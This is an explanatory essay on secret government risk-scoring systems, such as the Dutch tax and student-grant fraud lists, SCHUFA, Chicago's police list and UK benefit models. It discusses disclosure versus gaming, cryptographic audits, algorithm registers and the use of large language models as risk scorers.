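Access requests can uncover a risk score. In April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal ruled on requests by drivers for Uber and its rival Ola. The Ola drivers won access to information that included a "fraud probability score" the company held on them. But six months later, another Dutch court held Uber liable for more than half a million euros in penalties because it had still not given two drivers a proper explanation. The Digital Omnibus could make access requests easier to refuse.

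### Donated credit reports

OpenSCHUFA, an earlier project that helped inspire the Uber audit, tried the same approach on a risk score. In 2018 two German campaign groups, Open Knowledge Foundation Deutschland and AlgorithmWatch, asked people to request their reports from the credit bureau SCHUFA and donate copies. A few thousand did, and journalists at *Der Spiegel* and the public broadcaster Bayerischer Rundfunk analysed them. Among other things, they found people whom SCHUFA rated as an increased risk even though it had no negative information about them.

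The project didn't recover SCHUFA's formula. The donors had chosen to take part, and SCHUFA holds files on more than 60 million people, so the reports couldn't show how common any problem was. The reports also didn't record who later failed to repay a debt, so a person with a clean file and a poor score might be a false positive or might belong to a group that defaults more often. The donors could show that the score used more than a person's own payment record, but only SCHUFA and its lenders had the data to test whether that was justified.

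### Letters to 270,000 people

SCHUFA's donors knew whom to ask, but most people recorded in the Fraude Signalering Voorziening (FSV, "fraud signalling facility") did not know there was anything to ask about. From 2012 the Dutch tax authority, the Belastingdienst, used this database to record anything that looked odd in a tax return or benefit application. It switched FSV off on 27 February 2020 because the database broke privacy law. Officials had kept data too long and stored data they shouldn't have, and too many of them had access.

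In January 2021 parliament told the government to inform everyone on the FSV list, and in April it asked the government to give the reasons too. The Belastingdienst's *Burgers informeren over hun FSV-registratie en de reden daarvan* reports that the tax authority sent about 202,000 letters between the end of March and the middle of June 2021, then spent two years reconstructing why each person was listed. Staff searched officials' typed notes for 3,848 keywords and found more than 200 reasons. The most common was a tax deduction for healthcare costs, with 48,796 cases. In another 14,259 cases a municipality had only asked for the person's data, which the authority says was never a sign of risk.

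Some of the reasons for listing people could no longer be recovered. FSV had absorbed the records of an older system, Dagboek PIT, which dated from 2001. In 17,641 letters, the authority gave the name of that system as the reason. After a further search, it found the actual reason in 2,124 of these cases. The remaining people, about 15,500, know which list their name came from but not why they were on it.

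More than 270,000 people received at least one letter. By April 2023, 14,251 of them, about 5%, had asked to see their data. 6,310 people reported that they thought the listing had harmed them. In the 1992 study, a similar share of people refused credit, 8%, asked to see their report. The letters stated that most recipients would not have noticed any consequences, which may have reassured some who should have looked at their data.

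The Belastingdienst also investigated how being listed in FSV had affected each person. According to its *Aanvulling Eindrapport Motie Snels*, it finished in January 2025, almost five years after it switched FSV off.

| Finding | People |
|---|---|
| No effect | 156,412 |
| Something happened, but the authority found another explanation | 135,771 |
| The listing had an effect | 12,847 |
| Total | 305,030 |

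In most of the 12,847 cases, officials had kept a person under intensive supervision for too long, often for more than six years. The authority told 9,258 people that the listing had affected them and had paid 7,340 of them by January 2025. The finance ministry (Ministerie van Financiën, 2023) set the basic payment at €375 because Dutch courts usually award between €250 and €500 for such harm. Some people qualified for €750. Almost everyone else got an apology and a sentence saying that the authority did not see them as a fraudster. The authority sent no closing letter to 24,787 people it could not trace or to 10,144 who had died.

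The middle row of the table is the hardest to accept. If officials had corrected someone's tax return and a report on file gave a reason, the authority concluded that FSV had not caused the correction. But such a report explains what was wrong with the return, not why an official checked that return instead of a neighbour's. Two people may make the same mistake, and only the one on the list may have to pay for it. The listed person could not check whether this had happened to her, because she would need to know how often officials examined similar people who weren't listed.

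The finance ministry also investigated whether officials had passed FSV data to other public bodies. It found about 300 messages in shared mailboxes that had done so, concerning 510 people. The recipients said they could identify no consequences. Officials may also have passed on information by telephone, but the ministry concluded that nobody could now establish whether they had.

### Student grants

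DUO, the Dutch student-finance agency, scored far more people than it ever wrote to. Students who lived away from their parents got a larger grant, and DUO wanted to find those who only pretended to have moved out. It scored every recipient, adding risk points for a vocational course, a young age and an address near their parents. Staff then reviewed the resulting list and chose whom to visit at home. Between 2012 and 2023 DUO scored more than 350,000 students, according to *Auditing a Dutch Public Sector Risk Profiling Algorithm* (Holstege, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2025).

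No single student could have seen the pattern. *10,000 students accused of grant fraud to be refunded* (Dutch News, 2024) recounts how journalists asked 32 lawyers about their student clients. Algorithm Audit, a non-profit auditing group, reports that 367 of the 376 students had a migration background. This was weak evidence by itself, since students who hire a lawyer may differ from those who just pay. But it was enough for the education minister to stop the selection immediately in June 2023 and order an investigation.

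The Ministerie van OCW (2024), the education ministry, summarised the investigators' findings for parliament. Compared with students of Dutch origin, those with a non-European migration background were twice as likely to get a high-risk label and six times as likely to be chosen by staff for a home visit. Staff had therefore made the bias worse, but the investigators found no sign that individual officials had done so on purpose. They suspected that the cause was working instructions, such as one that excluded student residences from visits. DUO had also visited some students at random in 2014 and 2017. Those checks showed that age and type of course did not predict misuse well enough to justify using them, while distance from the parents had some predictive value for certain groups.

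DUO could have found this out years earlier from its own random checks, and the ministry admits that it and DUO had not acted properly on earlier warnings. Measuring the effect on migrants was harder because DUO did not hold data on students' origins. The auditors had to get totals from the national statistics office. Holstege and colleagues tested a method that does not need such data. A program repeatedly splits the students into groups wherever the high-risk labels vary most, then checks on separate data whether the group labelled high-risk most often differs from the rest. On data for 298,882 students, it picked out a group that was more often taking vocational courses and living near their parents. This nearly describes DUO's own rule, and the national statistics were needed to show that such students more often had a non-European background.

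The government apologised in March 2024. A month later it sent personal letters of apology to about 5,000 students, the only ones whose data it could still use, and invited them to talk to officials, which 83 did. That October a court threw out DUO's evidence against one student because of the discriminatory selection, and the ministry expected to lose every similar case. In November it announced that it would cancel every fine and repayment demand that had resulted from the selection since 2012. The cancellation covered about 10,000 students and would cost €47 million, plus €14 million to administer. The first repayments began in September 2025.

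Compensation comes on top of this. In April 2026 the Ministerie van OCW (2026) set out its offers:

- €2,000 plus interest for about 10,000 students whom DUO had penalised, who can instead ask DUO to assess their individual losses;
- €500 for about 12,000 students who had only had a home visit;
- the same amounts for students checked in pilot projects between 2009 and 2012, at most 4,000 people, if they come forward.

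The ministry expects this to cost about €80 million, half of it for administration, and to take until 2030. DUO doesn't have precise records of the pilot students, so it will put a notice on its website and rely on them to see it.

The ministry accepts that some of the money will go to students who did cheat. It has no lawful evidence of where any of these students lived and can't collect any now, so after 11 years DUO could only cancel all the penalties. If DUO had told students in 2012 how it chose them, each could have argued her own case while neighbours still remembered her, and the agency could have kept the justified penalties.

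DUO scored 350,000 students but never visited the great majority of them, and neither scheme covers those it didn't visit. The tax authority tried to write to everyone on its list, while DUO's ministry is writing only to students who were checked. Unvisited students may have lost nothing, but DUO scored them too, using criteria that the Dutch data protection authority found had no objective justification, according to Computable.

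### Publishing a score without names

The Chicago police department's Strategic Subject List, which began in 2013, ranked people by how likely they were to shoot someone or be shot. In 2017 the city published the list with the names removed, without telling anyone which score was theirs. It contained 398,684 people, with scores of up to 500.

Analysts who fitted their own formulas to the data found that being young raised a score most and that gang membership hardly mattered, which most people would not have guessed from the police's descriptions. But a man who suspected he was on the list could only look for a row that seemed to match his age and arrests. Some of the highest-ranked people had learned of their status earlier, when officers came to their homes to warn them.

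RAND evaluated the first version of the Chicago police's risk list, which named 426 people. The people on it were no less likely to be shot or killed than similar people who were not, but they were more likely to be arrested for a shooting. The police may have used the list to look for suspects rather than to prevent violence. In the year that RAND studied, three of the city's 405 murder victims were on the list. The department stopped using it in 2019. RAND did not need help from the people on the list to evaluate it, but its results could not show whether any particular person was listed by mistake.

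### Britain's benefit models

British campaigners have spent years getting partial answers about fraud models at the Department for Work and Pensions (DWP). In 2021 the legal campaign group Foxglove and the Greater Manchester Coalition of Disabled People began investigating one model, which they feared was singling out disabled claimants, and planned to sue. Foxglove's *We forced the DWP to explain its benefits fraud algorithm* reports that, after three years, they had learned that the model scored each claimant. Caseworkers, however, reviewed a random mix of high- and low-scoring cases without seeing the scores. Foxglove concluded that, as far as it could tell, the model was not causing unfair investigations of disabled people, and dropped the case.

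This disclosure favoured the operator, which is rare, but it took three years to get information the department could have published at the start. It still relies on the department's own description. The design would also let the department measure how good its score is, because staff check both kinds of case without knowing the scores. Foxglove reports no such measurement.

The UK Department for Work and Pensions uses a model to check claims for Universal Credit advances, which are loans to people waiting for their first benefit payment. The model scores almost a million claims a year, according to Big Brother Watch's *Secretive DWP Welfare Algorithms Put Millions' Rights at Risk*. The civil liberties group obtained internal documents that show the same kinds of disparity, including by nationality, as the department's February 2024 assessment.

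| What came out about the advances model | What the department held back |
|---|---|
| That it exists, and roughly how many claims it scores | How people come to be flagged |
| Which characteristics show disparities | The full scale of the disparities, for years |
| That internal fairness analyses exist | Its assessment of the risks to claimants' data, which it went to court to protect |

The Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) sometimes gave its conclusions without the evidence. It told parliament that its fairness results "do not present any immediate concerns" before it had published them, according to Public Law Project's *DWP's annual report leaves many questions about AI and automation unanswered*. The Canary, a left-wing news site, reports that a fairness assessment the department has since published confirms that the model was more likely to refer non-UK nationals as possible fraud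 cases. Big Brother Watch also found that the department was withholding some details it had released earlier.

Campaigners with lawyers and time obtained all of this information. A claimant whose advance is late can't tell whether the model flagged her. Knowing that it flags people of her nationality more often doesn't help her much, though she can now complain to her member of parliament about the policy.

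### How late the news came

| System | First use | When the public or the people listed could learn of it | State of the system by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| US traveller ratings (ATS) | 1999 | 2006 | Running, and it carried on |
| Rotterdam's fraud model | 2017 | 2023, for the full picture | Stopped two years earlier |
| Dutch tax list (FSV) | 2012, with entries from 2001 | Letters from 2021 | Stopped a year earlier |
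| Dutch student grants (DUO) | 2012, with pilots from 2009 | 2023 | Running, and it stopped within days |

Two of the four systems were no longer running, so the people they had scored could seek an apology or money but couldn't influence how officials scored them.

These delays understate how long scoring systems stay secret, because the table can include only systems that surfaced. Suppose that 100 systems start in the same year and that each has a 10% chance of coming to light in any year it is still secret. After ten years, about 65 will have surfaced, after an average of 4.6 years, and anyone who studied only those 65 would conclude that such systems stay secret for less than five years on average. The true average is ten years, because the other 35 will stay secret for more than a decade. The 10% is invented, and nobody can estimate the real figure because nobody knows how many systems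 remain secret.

The systems that come to light are probably not typical either. DUO sent inspectors to students' homes and MiDAS seized people's money, so the people affected had strong reasons to hire lawyers. A score that only moves someone down a waiting list or gets them a slightly worse offer gives them little reason to do so. An accurate and careful system would also produce fewer complaints, so these cases can't show how often secret scoring goes wrong.

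## Would disclosure make the scores useless?

Operators who kept a scoring system secret have usually argued that anyone who knows how a score works can beat it. The Dutch State made this argument when it refused to show SyRI's model even to the judges. The argument is right about some inputs and some evaders, but it rarely justifies hiding everything about a score, and it hardly ever justifies hiding that the score exists.

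Most of the evidence is mathematical models and legal analysis. Neither side can cite a government score that somebody measured before and after its publication.

### What secrecy protects

Gaming means changing one's behaviour or data to lower a score without lowering the real risk. *Strategic Games and Algorithmic Secrecy* (Cofone and Strandburg, 2019) collects examples of officials who feared it. An FBI unit chief said in an affidavit that if the bureau discussed its phone-tracking devices in court, suspects could develop countermeasures. New York's police objected to handing over data on street stops because it would show where and how often officers stopped people.

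An automated score is more vulnerable to gaming than an official. A smuggler who finds a gap in a score can use it at every airport until someone changes the model, while fooling one officer gets him through only once. An officer may also notice that suspicious people have started wearing suits, but a fixed model gives the same result for the same data.

Gaming the scores would also make the burden on innocent people harder to justify. If half of the 8,000 people correctly flagged in the worked example learned to avoid detection, the share of correct flags would fall from 7.4% to 3.8%. The authority would still flag 99,900 innocent people but catch only half as many true cases.

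Tipping off a suspect is a separate worry from revealing the scoring rule. A trader who learns that the tax office has flagged him can destroy invoices before the investigator arrives, even if he doesn't know why.

Companies add that rivals could copy a published model that took years to build. Disclosure can also expose other people. A claimant's file may name the neighbour who reported her, and even records without names, such as Chicago's published police list, may let readers recognise someone they know.

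### A game between the scorer and the scored

Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues (2015), in *Strategic Classification*, turned gaming into a game with two players. The first, called Jury, publishes a rule that accepts or rejects people. The second, called Contestant, reads the rule and may change his data before Jury applies it, but every change has a cost. Acceptance is worth +1 to him and rejection −1, so he gains 2 by getting from one to the other. He therefore makes a change only if it gets him accepted and costs less than 2:

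result after gaming = the best f(y) among all y with c(x, y) < 2

Here x is his true data, y is the data he could show instead, c(x, y) is the cost of the change, and f is Jury's rule.

In an invented example, a smuggler pays cash for his tickets and flies every week through a city where he collects goods. Paying by card would make him worse off by 0.5, because it leaves a trail. Giving up the weekly trips would make him worse off by 5, because his trade depends on them.

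| Published rule: search everyone who | Cheapest way to pass | Cost | What the smuggler does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pays cash | Pay by card | 0.5 | Pays by card and passes |
| Flies through the city weekly | Stop flying there | 5 | Carries on, and officers search him |
| Does both | Pay by card | 0.5 | Pays by card and passes |
| Does either | Change both | 5.5 | Carries on, and officers search him |

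Publication makes the cash rule useless but does not weaken the rule about trips. Requiring both signs makes the score as weak as the input that is easiest to change. Searching people who show either sign still works, but it means searching everyone who pays cash. If the authority kept its rule secret, it would catch the smuggler under all four rules, so secrecy does have value when inputs are easy to change.

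That value may not last. Hardt and colleagues point out that rules leak and that outsiders can often learn them from the results. Suppose officers search 80% of passengers who pay cash and 1% of those who pay by card. A smuggling ring could send ten couriers with empty bags, five paying cash and five paying by card. Officers would probably search about four of the cash payers and none of the card payers. The ring would have learned the rule for the price of ten tickets, while an innocent woman who flies twice a year could not work it out.

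Jury can also allow for gaming when it sets the threshold. The paper's main example is a school that favours children from homes with many books, which parents can buy once they know the rule. Suppose the school wants homes with at least 100 books, and each extra book costs a family 0.05. If the school publishes a threshold of 100, any family with 61 books will buy 39 more, for 1.95. If it publishes 139, only families that already have at least 100 will find it worthwhile to buy the rest. The school then admits the children it wanted, but honest families with 100 books have to buy 39 more to qualify.

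This works only if buying books is equally burdensome for every family. A family that finds it half as burdensome can go from 60 books to 139 at a cost of less than 2, so the threshold that suits most families lets richer ones pass by buying more books.

Hardt and colleagues found efficient ways to compute a nearly optimal rule when the cost of a change has a simple form, as it does with books. For general costs they proved that the problem is NP-hard, and *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (2026) likewise describes finding the best rule as computationally intractable. Hardt and colleagues also tested their method on real spam reviews from Apontador, a Brazilian social network, and simulated how the spammers would react. It beat a standard classifier even when there was only a little gaming.

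### When knowing the rule helps an evader

Cofone and Strandburg think that operators exaggerate the danger of disclosure. They argue that it does harm only when four conditions hold together. The score must rely on a loose proxy for what the operator cares about. People must be able to change that input and find it worthwhile to do so. They must know enough about how the model combines its inputs to change the right ones. And the change must leave their real risk the same.

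Many inputs fail these conditions. Rotterdam's fraud model, for example, relied most on age and also gave higher risk scores to people with poor Dutch. A claimant cannot change her age, and one who improves her Dutch is presumably less likely to misread a form. Hiding those inputs gave the city no protection against fraud. It might have had a reason to hide the model's use of caseworkers' comments on appearance, since a claimant can dress differently for an interview.

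Some reactions to a published rule are welcome. A borrower who starts paying her debts on time because that raises her credit score has also become a safer borrower. More controversially, Cofone and Strandburg defend some people who manipulate a score that is inaccurate for them, such as a job applicant who changes the name on an application to get past a biased screening program.

They also argue that complexity protects a model, because an evader would have to coordinate changes to many inputs at once. That is convincing if he has only a list of inputs, but much less so if he has the model itself. He could then run altered copies of his own record through it, as the reporters did in Rotterdam, to find the easiest change that works.

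Police work offers the best examples for defenders of secrecy. Cofone and Strandburg concede that a gang's meeting place may be an excellent sign of drug dealing until the gang learns that the police are watching it. The gang can then easily meet elsewhere, which makes the sign useless.

The limited field evidence comes mainly from credit. Cofone and Strandburg say that Canadian banks have used open criteria for mortgage risk since 2008 without visible gaming, because applicants cannot easily fake income or employment, but they offer no measurements. American lenders still use credit scores even though their refusal notices list the main factors that lowered the applicant's score. In Germany, campaigners could not recover SCHUFA's formula from a few thousand donated reports. We can learn little from these examples about smugglers, who have more to gain from gaming a score than credit applicants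 do, and more help doing it.

Companies may even profit from making their algorithms transparent. *Algorithmic Transparency with Strategic Users* (2020) uses a mathematical model to identify a broad set of conditions under which they do.

Operators choose how easy their scores are to game. An agency can use data that are cheap to collect and then defend secrecy because those data are easy to fake, or it can pay for better data. Strandburg told NYU Law's *Inner Workings* that the argument about gaming sometimes seemed to be an excuse for not debating trade secrecy. Cofone and Strandburg (2026) propose distinguishing excuses from real concerns by examining what kinds of mistakes a system makes and how its decisions affect different groups. Those patterns can show that an operator is using secrecy to hide bias or poor work, and publishing them reveals nothing about the scoring rule.

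### Disclosure by degrees

An operator does not have to choose between publishing everything and publishing nothing.

| What the operator discloses | What scored people could then evaluate | What an evader would gain |
|---|---|---|
| That the score exists, and its purpose | Whether they accept such scoring at all | Very little |
| Error rates, overall and by group | Whether the score is worth the harm, and who bears it | A rough idea of his odds |
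| The inputs, without their weights | Whether each fact should count, and whether their own data are right | Ideas for changes, but no assurance that they will work |
| The whole rule, with weights and threshold | How the score would treat any case, including their own | Exact instructions, if some inputs are cheap to change |
| Each person's own score | Whether it is wrong about them | A warning, and a way to test changes |
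| Any of these after a delay | The same things, too late to prevent the harm | Little, unless the current rule resembles the old one |

Disclosing that a scoring system exists turns a deep secret into a shallow one. This probably does the operator little harm, since the US government went on using the Automated Targeting System (ATS) after announcing it. A professional smuggler probably assumes that border officers use computers, so disclosure mostly informs people who had no reason to think about it.

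If the authority in the worked example immediately told all 10,000,000 people their individual scores, it would warn 8,000 wrongdoers that they were under suspicion and assure another 2,000 that it had missed them. People could also use their scores to work out the scoring rule. If a score is a weighted sum of 15 inputs, 16 people whose files differ in the right ways could pool their scores and calculate every weight.

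Delaying disclosure deals with tipping off, because a suspect cannot destroy evidence that investigators already have. A smuggler who asks for his score would also learn only about last year's rule, which may have changed. But the delay has to be short enough that people can still find the evidence to defend themselves, which they had trouble doing under both DUO and Robodebt.

### Proving something about a hidden score

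Cryptography offers ways to check claims about a score without seeing it. The simplest is a commitment, which works like a sealed envelope that the authority hands over in advance:

1. The authority adds a long random number to the file that contains its model. It runs both through a hash function, a calculation that turns any file into a short string of characters.
2. It publishes the string. Nobody can recover the model from the string, and the authority cannot feasibly construct another model that gives the same one.
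3. It uses the model to score people.
4. In a later dispute, it gives the model and the random number to a judge or auditor, who repeats the calculation. If the strings match, this is the model the authority committed to.

An authority that has committed to its model this way cannot write a fairer one for an audit and present it as the original. It could still have scored people with a different model. To rule that out, it would also have to commit to each person's data and score.

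Another type of commitment lets outsiders count flags without learning whom the authority flagged. For each person, the authority publishes

C = g^m · h^r

where m is 1 if it flagged the person and 0 if not, r is a random number it keeps secret, and g and h are public constants, with all arithmetic done modulo a large prime. Multiplying two of these gives g^(m₁+m₂) · h^(r₁+r₂), which is a commitment to the sum of the flags.

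Suppose the authority publishes 5,000,000 such numbers for women and 5,000,000 for men, then reveals only the total of the m's and the total of the r's for each list. Anyone can check these totals by multiplying the published numbers in each list. If the m's total 60,000 for women and 47,900 for men, the public learns that the authority flagged 1.2% of women and 0.96% of men, but nothing about any individual. If the authority gives a woman her own r, she can also check that it counted her correctly.

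The authority could cheat by setting some m to −3, which would lower the total. To prevent this, it must add a zero-knowledge proof for each number, which convinces a checker that m is 0 or 1 and reveals nothing else. In a basic version, the checker sends a random challenge in each round, and a cheating authority can answer it only half the time. It would pass 20 rounds less than once in a million attempts.

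A zero-knowledge fairness proof extends this to the model's calculations. The authority commits to its model and a set of test records, and states a claim, such as that the model flags innocent people in two groups at rates within one percentage point of each other. Its software breaks the calculation into many small arithmetic steps and proves that each one is correct. Checking the proof takes far less work than producing it, and the checker never sees the model or the records.

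*Beyond Privacy Trade-offs with Structured Transparency* (Trask, Bluemke and colleagues, 2020) describes the general aim of such tools as enforcing a decision about who may know what, when, and what they may do with it. A bomb-sniffing dog is a low-tech example, since it can show whether a bag contains explosives without revealing what else is in it. The paper divides the task into five parts and illustrates them with a letter.

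| Part | For a letter | For an audit of a benefit-fraud score |
|---|---|---|
| Input privacy | An envelope | The auditor gets error rates without seeing anyone's file |
| Output privacy | Leaving sensitive details out | Random noise in the rates, so that they give away no single claimant |
| Input verification | A signature | The tax authority digitally signs its wage records |
| Output verification | A wax seal | A proof that the committed model produced the rates |
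| Flow governance | A safe with a combination lock | Nobody can change the arrangement without the regulator's agreement |

A proof can verify where a score's inputs came from and how they were processed without showing that the output is correct. A signature establishes who supplied a record, but the record can still be false, and even true records may not support the conclusion. In the invented Robodebt case, the government could have proved cryptographically that the employer's figure was genuine and the averaging was done correctly, and still charged the woman money she did not owe.

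Proofs about accuracy have the same weakness. The authority in the worked example could prove that 12.0% of its flags ended in a confirmed case, even though wrongful confirmations had raised that figure from 7.4%. It would also have chosen the measure of accuracy. Sweden's benefit agency could have validly proved that its model met the agency's own fairness standard. Students whom DUO's staff chose for home visits would have learned nothing from a proof about the score alone.

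These methods also work only if someone outside the authority receives the commitment. An authority that publishes a commitment reveals that it has a model. It could give the commitment only to a regulator, but then the people scored would have to trust the regulator. Trask and colleagues list the question of who oversees the overseer among the basic obstacles to sharing information safely.

### Registers

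Disclosing that a score exists takes little effort and gives evaders almost no help. This is usually done through an algorithm register. *Are Algorithm Registers Transparent?* (Peljto, Heilmann and Cerrato, 2026) traces the idea to Amsterdam and Helsinki, which opened the first city registers in September 2020. A survey published in 2025 counted 34 registers in the EU.

Authorities have often left the systems that matter most here out of public registers. Critics of the Amsterdam and Helsinki registers found that they covered mostly uncontroversial municipal uses and omitted welfare-fraud detection and predictive policing. The Netherlands opened a national register in December 2022, but a 2024 study found that more than half of Dutch municipalities had entered nothing. Only 5% of entries included an assessment of the effects on fundamental rights, and watchdogs said the information was of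 limited use to them. Britain set a standard for such entries in 2021 and made it mandatory for central government departments in 2024. A 2024 comparison of five jurisdictions found that none had comprehensive, legally enforceable disclosure rules.

Germany has no national register. Peljto and colleagues turned a detailed proposal for one into checklists and used them to grade two existing platforms from the outside. The Marktplatz der KI-Möglichkeiten ("marketplace of AI opportunities"), the closer of the two to a register, lists AI systems in public administration. It opened in January 2025 with 46 systems in use and had 115 by May 2026, along with 205 that were planned or being phased out. Authorities take part voluntarily.

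The marketplace has fields for data protection assessments, but they were empty, without explanation, for every system the researchers analysed. The researchers found no entries from the federal criminal police or the federal police, despite credible reports that German police use AI. The other platform, Plattform Lernende Systeme, mainly presents research and industry projects and publishes nothing about their risks. Neither platform lets citizens comment on a particular system. Because the study relied on public pages, it could not establish how carefully officials check the entries.

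Registers may do more good inside government than outside. The Dutch study found that filling in an entry made civil servants think about whether a system was justified and what law allowed it.

The AI Act will require a public EU database of high-risk AI systems, which was not yet operating when Peljto and colleagues checked in early 2026. Operators will register systems for law enforcement, migration, asylum and border control in a section that the public cannot read. A European counterpart of ATS would be registered there if it counted as AI. But the European Commission's non-binding guidelines treat logistic regression, a common formula for risk scores, as an example of something that does not count as AI.

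### A public rule about secrets

A public law does at least allow the EU database to have a hidden section. In "Democratic Secrecy" (1999), the political theorist Dennis Thompson argued that citizens need information to hold officials to account, but that some policies they would support work only if officials keep the details secret. He concluded that officials may keep a policy secret if the public can debate the decision to allow that kind of secrecy.

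The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Publicity* (2005) gives the example of a raid on the mafia, which would fail if the state announced the date but isn't unjust merely because it needs surprise. Citizens can openly approve a rule that lets police conceal the dates of raids. They can even approve a rule that lets an agency refuse to confirm that a document exists, if they have debated the permitted reasons for refusing and somebody checks how the agency uses them.

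ATS failed this test before November 2006, because no public rule allowed officials to rate passengers without announcing it. SyRI did better, because a published statute authorised it and the government announced each project. However, Parliament had passed that statute without a debate. The EU database passes the test in principle.

The most serious difficulty is that when a legislature defines what citizens may know, the state ends up drawing the limits of its own secrecy, as the philosopher Dorota Mokrosinska's *The People's Right to Know and State Secrecy* (2018) shows. Mokrosinska's *Secrecy, Democracy, Necessity* (2026), on the Blog of the APA, adds that these limits tend to move. British law let ministers veto the release of documents in exceptional circumstances, and ministers used the veto to withhold Cabinet minutes on the Iraq war. The Information Commissioner observed that requests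 for important minutes would always count as exceptional.

A rule for risk scores would face the same pressure. If an agency may hide any score that disclosure would ruin, it will tend to believe that disclosure would ruin its own scores. A more precise rule would help only up to a point, because one precise enough to settle every case would describe the secret systems. It would help more if someone outside the agency approved each exemption and set an end date for it. The EU could also publish the number of systems in the hidden section of its database, since that number would not help smugglers.

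Mokrosinska doubts that necessity can ever justify such secrecy in advance. At most, on this view, citizens may look back at a secret measure and find no reason to regret it. Americans could not have made that judgement about ATS in 2006, because the government told them it had rated them but not how often the ratings had been right.

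## Do the same problems arise when a frontier model does the scoring?

Customs analysts wrote the rules of the Automated Targeting System (ATS) from past cases, and Rotterdam trained its fraud model on about 12,700 records of people it had already investigated. An official who uses a frontier model, one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time, doesn't need to write rules or collect training records. She can paste a person's file into the model, add a sentence of instruction and get a risk score. This makes secret scoring easier to start and harder to trace, but it also gives the scored person one new way to check the result.

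### From a file to a score

Today's frontier models are large language models, programs that learn from enormous amounts of text to predict what comes next. Scoring a person with one takes four steps:

1. The operator writes out what it holds on the person as text. This can include letters, interview notes and social media posts as well as facts such as age.
2. It adds an instruction, for example to rate from 0 to 100 how likely this passenger is to be smuggling.
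3. The model returns a number, a label or a paragraph.
4. The operator applies a threshold, as it would to any other score.

| | A trained classifier, such as Rotterdam's | A language model |
|---|---|---|
| What the operator needs first | Thousands of past cases with outcomes | A file and an instruction |
| What goes in | A fixed list of inputs (315 in Rotterdam) | Anything in writing |
| Where the rule is | In one model file, which the operator holds | Partly in the instruction and partly in the model, which the provider usually holds |
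| How the rule changes | Someone retrains the model | Someone edits a sentence, or the provider replaces the model |
| What remains afterwards | Code, a model file and training data | Perhaps only the scores |

The instruction given to the model is only part of the scoring rule. If an officer asks for passengers whose travel plans "do not fit together", nobody can tell from those words whether a ticket bought with cash or a particular meal would count, because that depends on the model's billions of parameters. The rule can also change overnight without any official deciding to change it, because the provider may release a new version of the model under the same name. And an official could score a million people once, in an afternoon, without building anything colleagues would consider a system.

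### What 50 million scores would cost

Providers charge by the token, a fragment of text that averages about three quarters of an English word. The price is higher for the tokens a model produces than for those it takes in:

cost = people × (tokens in × price in + tokens out × price out)

The table applies this to 50 million people. List prices change often, so the two price levels, one five times the other, are assumptions that readers can replace with their own.

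| For each person | Tokens in | Tokens out | Total at $1 per million in and $5 out | Total at $5 in and $25 out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three-page file, answer is a number | 2,200 | 50 | $122,500 | $612,500 |
| The same file, with written reasoning | 2,200 | 1,000 | $360,000 | $1,800,000 |
| Long file with social media posts, with reasoning | 20,200 | 1,000 | $1,260,000 | $6,300,000 |

The cheapest version costs about a quarter of a cent per person. Having officers spend five minutes on each file would take more than 4 million hours, or about 2,300 people working for a year. Amsterdam's Smart Check cost roughly €500,000 for a single city.

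The cost of a large scoring project used to offer some accidental protection, because the project needed a budget, a contractor and staff, and each left documents that a reporter could request. But a bill of $122,500 could go unnoticed in an existing software contract.

If the score performed like the one in the worked example, it would wrongly flag 499,500 of the 50 million people scored. At the invented figure of $50 each, their lost time would be worth about $25 million, roughly 200 times what the authority paid for the scores.

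### How good the scores are

*Evaluating language models as risk scores* (Cruz, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2024) tested 17 language models on answers to the US Census Bureau's American Community Survey. The main task was to estimate whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year. Each prompt described the survey, listed ten facts about one person in short lines such as "Age is: 50 years old", and asked the question in one of two ways.

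In the multiple-choice version, the model had to answer A or B. The researchers calculated the score from the probabilities that the model assigned to the two letters:

score = P(letter for "above $50,000") / (P(A) + P(B))

They ran each question with the answers in both orders and averaged the results, because models tend to favour one position. In the numeric version, they asked the models for a probability between 0 and 1. The test covered 160,000 people. The language models were not trained on the task, but the two conventional methods used for comparison were trained on data from 1.5 million other people.

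AUROC again measures ranking, here how reliably high earners score above low earners. Calibration measures how closely the scores match the true shares of high earners. If 1,000 people get a score of 0.7, about 700 of them should be high earners. The researchers sorted people into ten bands by score and averaged the gaps between the scores and the true shares. In the table, the multiple-choice result comes before the slash and the numeric-question result after it.

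| Method | Calibration error | AUROC | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 0.24 / 0.05 | 0.85 / 0.83 | 74% / 78% |
| Llama 3 70B, instruction-tuned | 0.27 / 0.25 | 0.86 / 0.84 | 69% / 67% |
| Yi 34B, instruction-tuned | 0.19 / 0.22 | 0.86 / 0.80 | 72% / 48% |
| Logistic regression | 0.03 | 0.79 | 74% |
| XGBoost (decision trees) | 0.00 | 0.90 | 82% |

These models ranked people better than a simple formula fitted to 1.5 million cases, even without seeing any examples, but their scores were poor estimates of anyone's actual chances. Changing only the form of the question cut GPT-4o mini's calibration error by four fifths and took Yi 34B from fairly accurate to slightly worse than a coin toss.

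Instruction tuning, the extra training that makes a model follow requests, usually made the multiple-choice scores less reliable by pushing them towards 0 or 1. This happened even when the prompt contained almost no information. Cruz and colleagues gave one model only a person's race and place of birth, then added facts two at a time. At every step, the tuned version's scores were much more spread out than the untuned version's.

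How much poor calibration matters depends on how the operator uses the score. Rotterdam referred the top tenth of its list for investigation, so only the ranking mattered. Amsterdam referred everyone who scored above 0.56, and with a fixed threshold, poor calibration changes how many people are flagged. Poor calibration matters most when the suspicion is rarely true. GPT-4o mini's calibration error of 0.05 was one of the best results, but that is five percentage points, 50 times the 0.1% base rate in the worked example.

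Some models also treated groups differently. Among people with the same true chance of a high income, the tuned version of Mixtral 8x22B scored Black people 0.17 lower on average than Asian people, and Yi 34B scored them 0.13 lower. Most of the other models showed no gaps that striking, and some untuned ones erred in the opposite direction. An operator that switched models could therefore change which group it disadvantaged without noticing.

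Income is also easier to guess from a short description than most things that authorities want to predict. The language models consistently did worse than the simple formula at predicting whether someone had recently moved house. Fraud and smuggling are probably more like moving house than like income, since the usual facts in a file are little help in predicting them.

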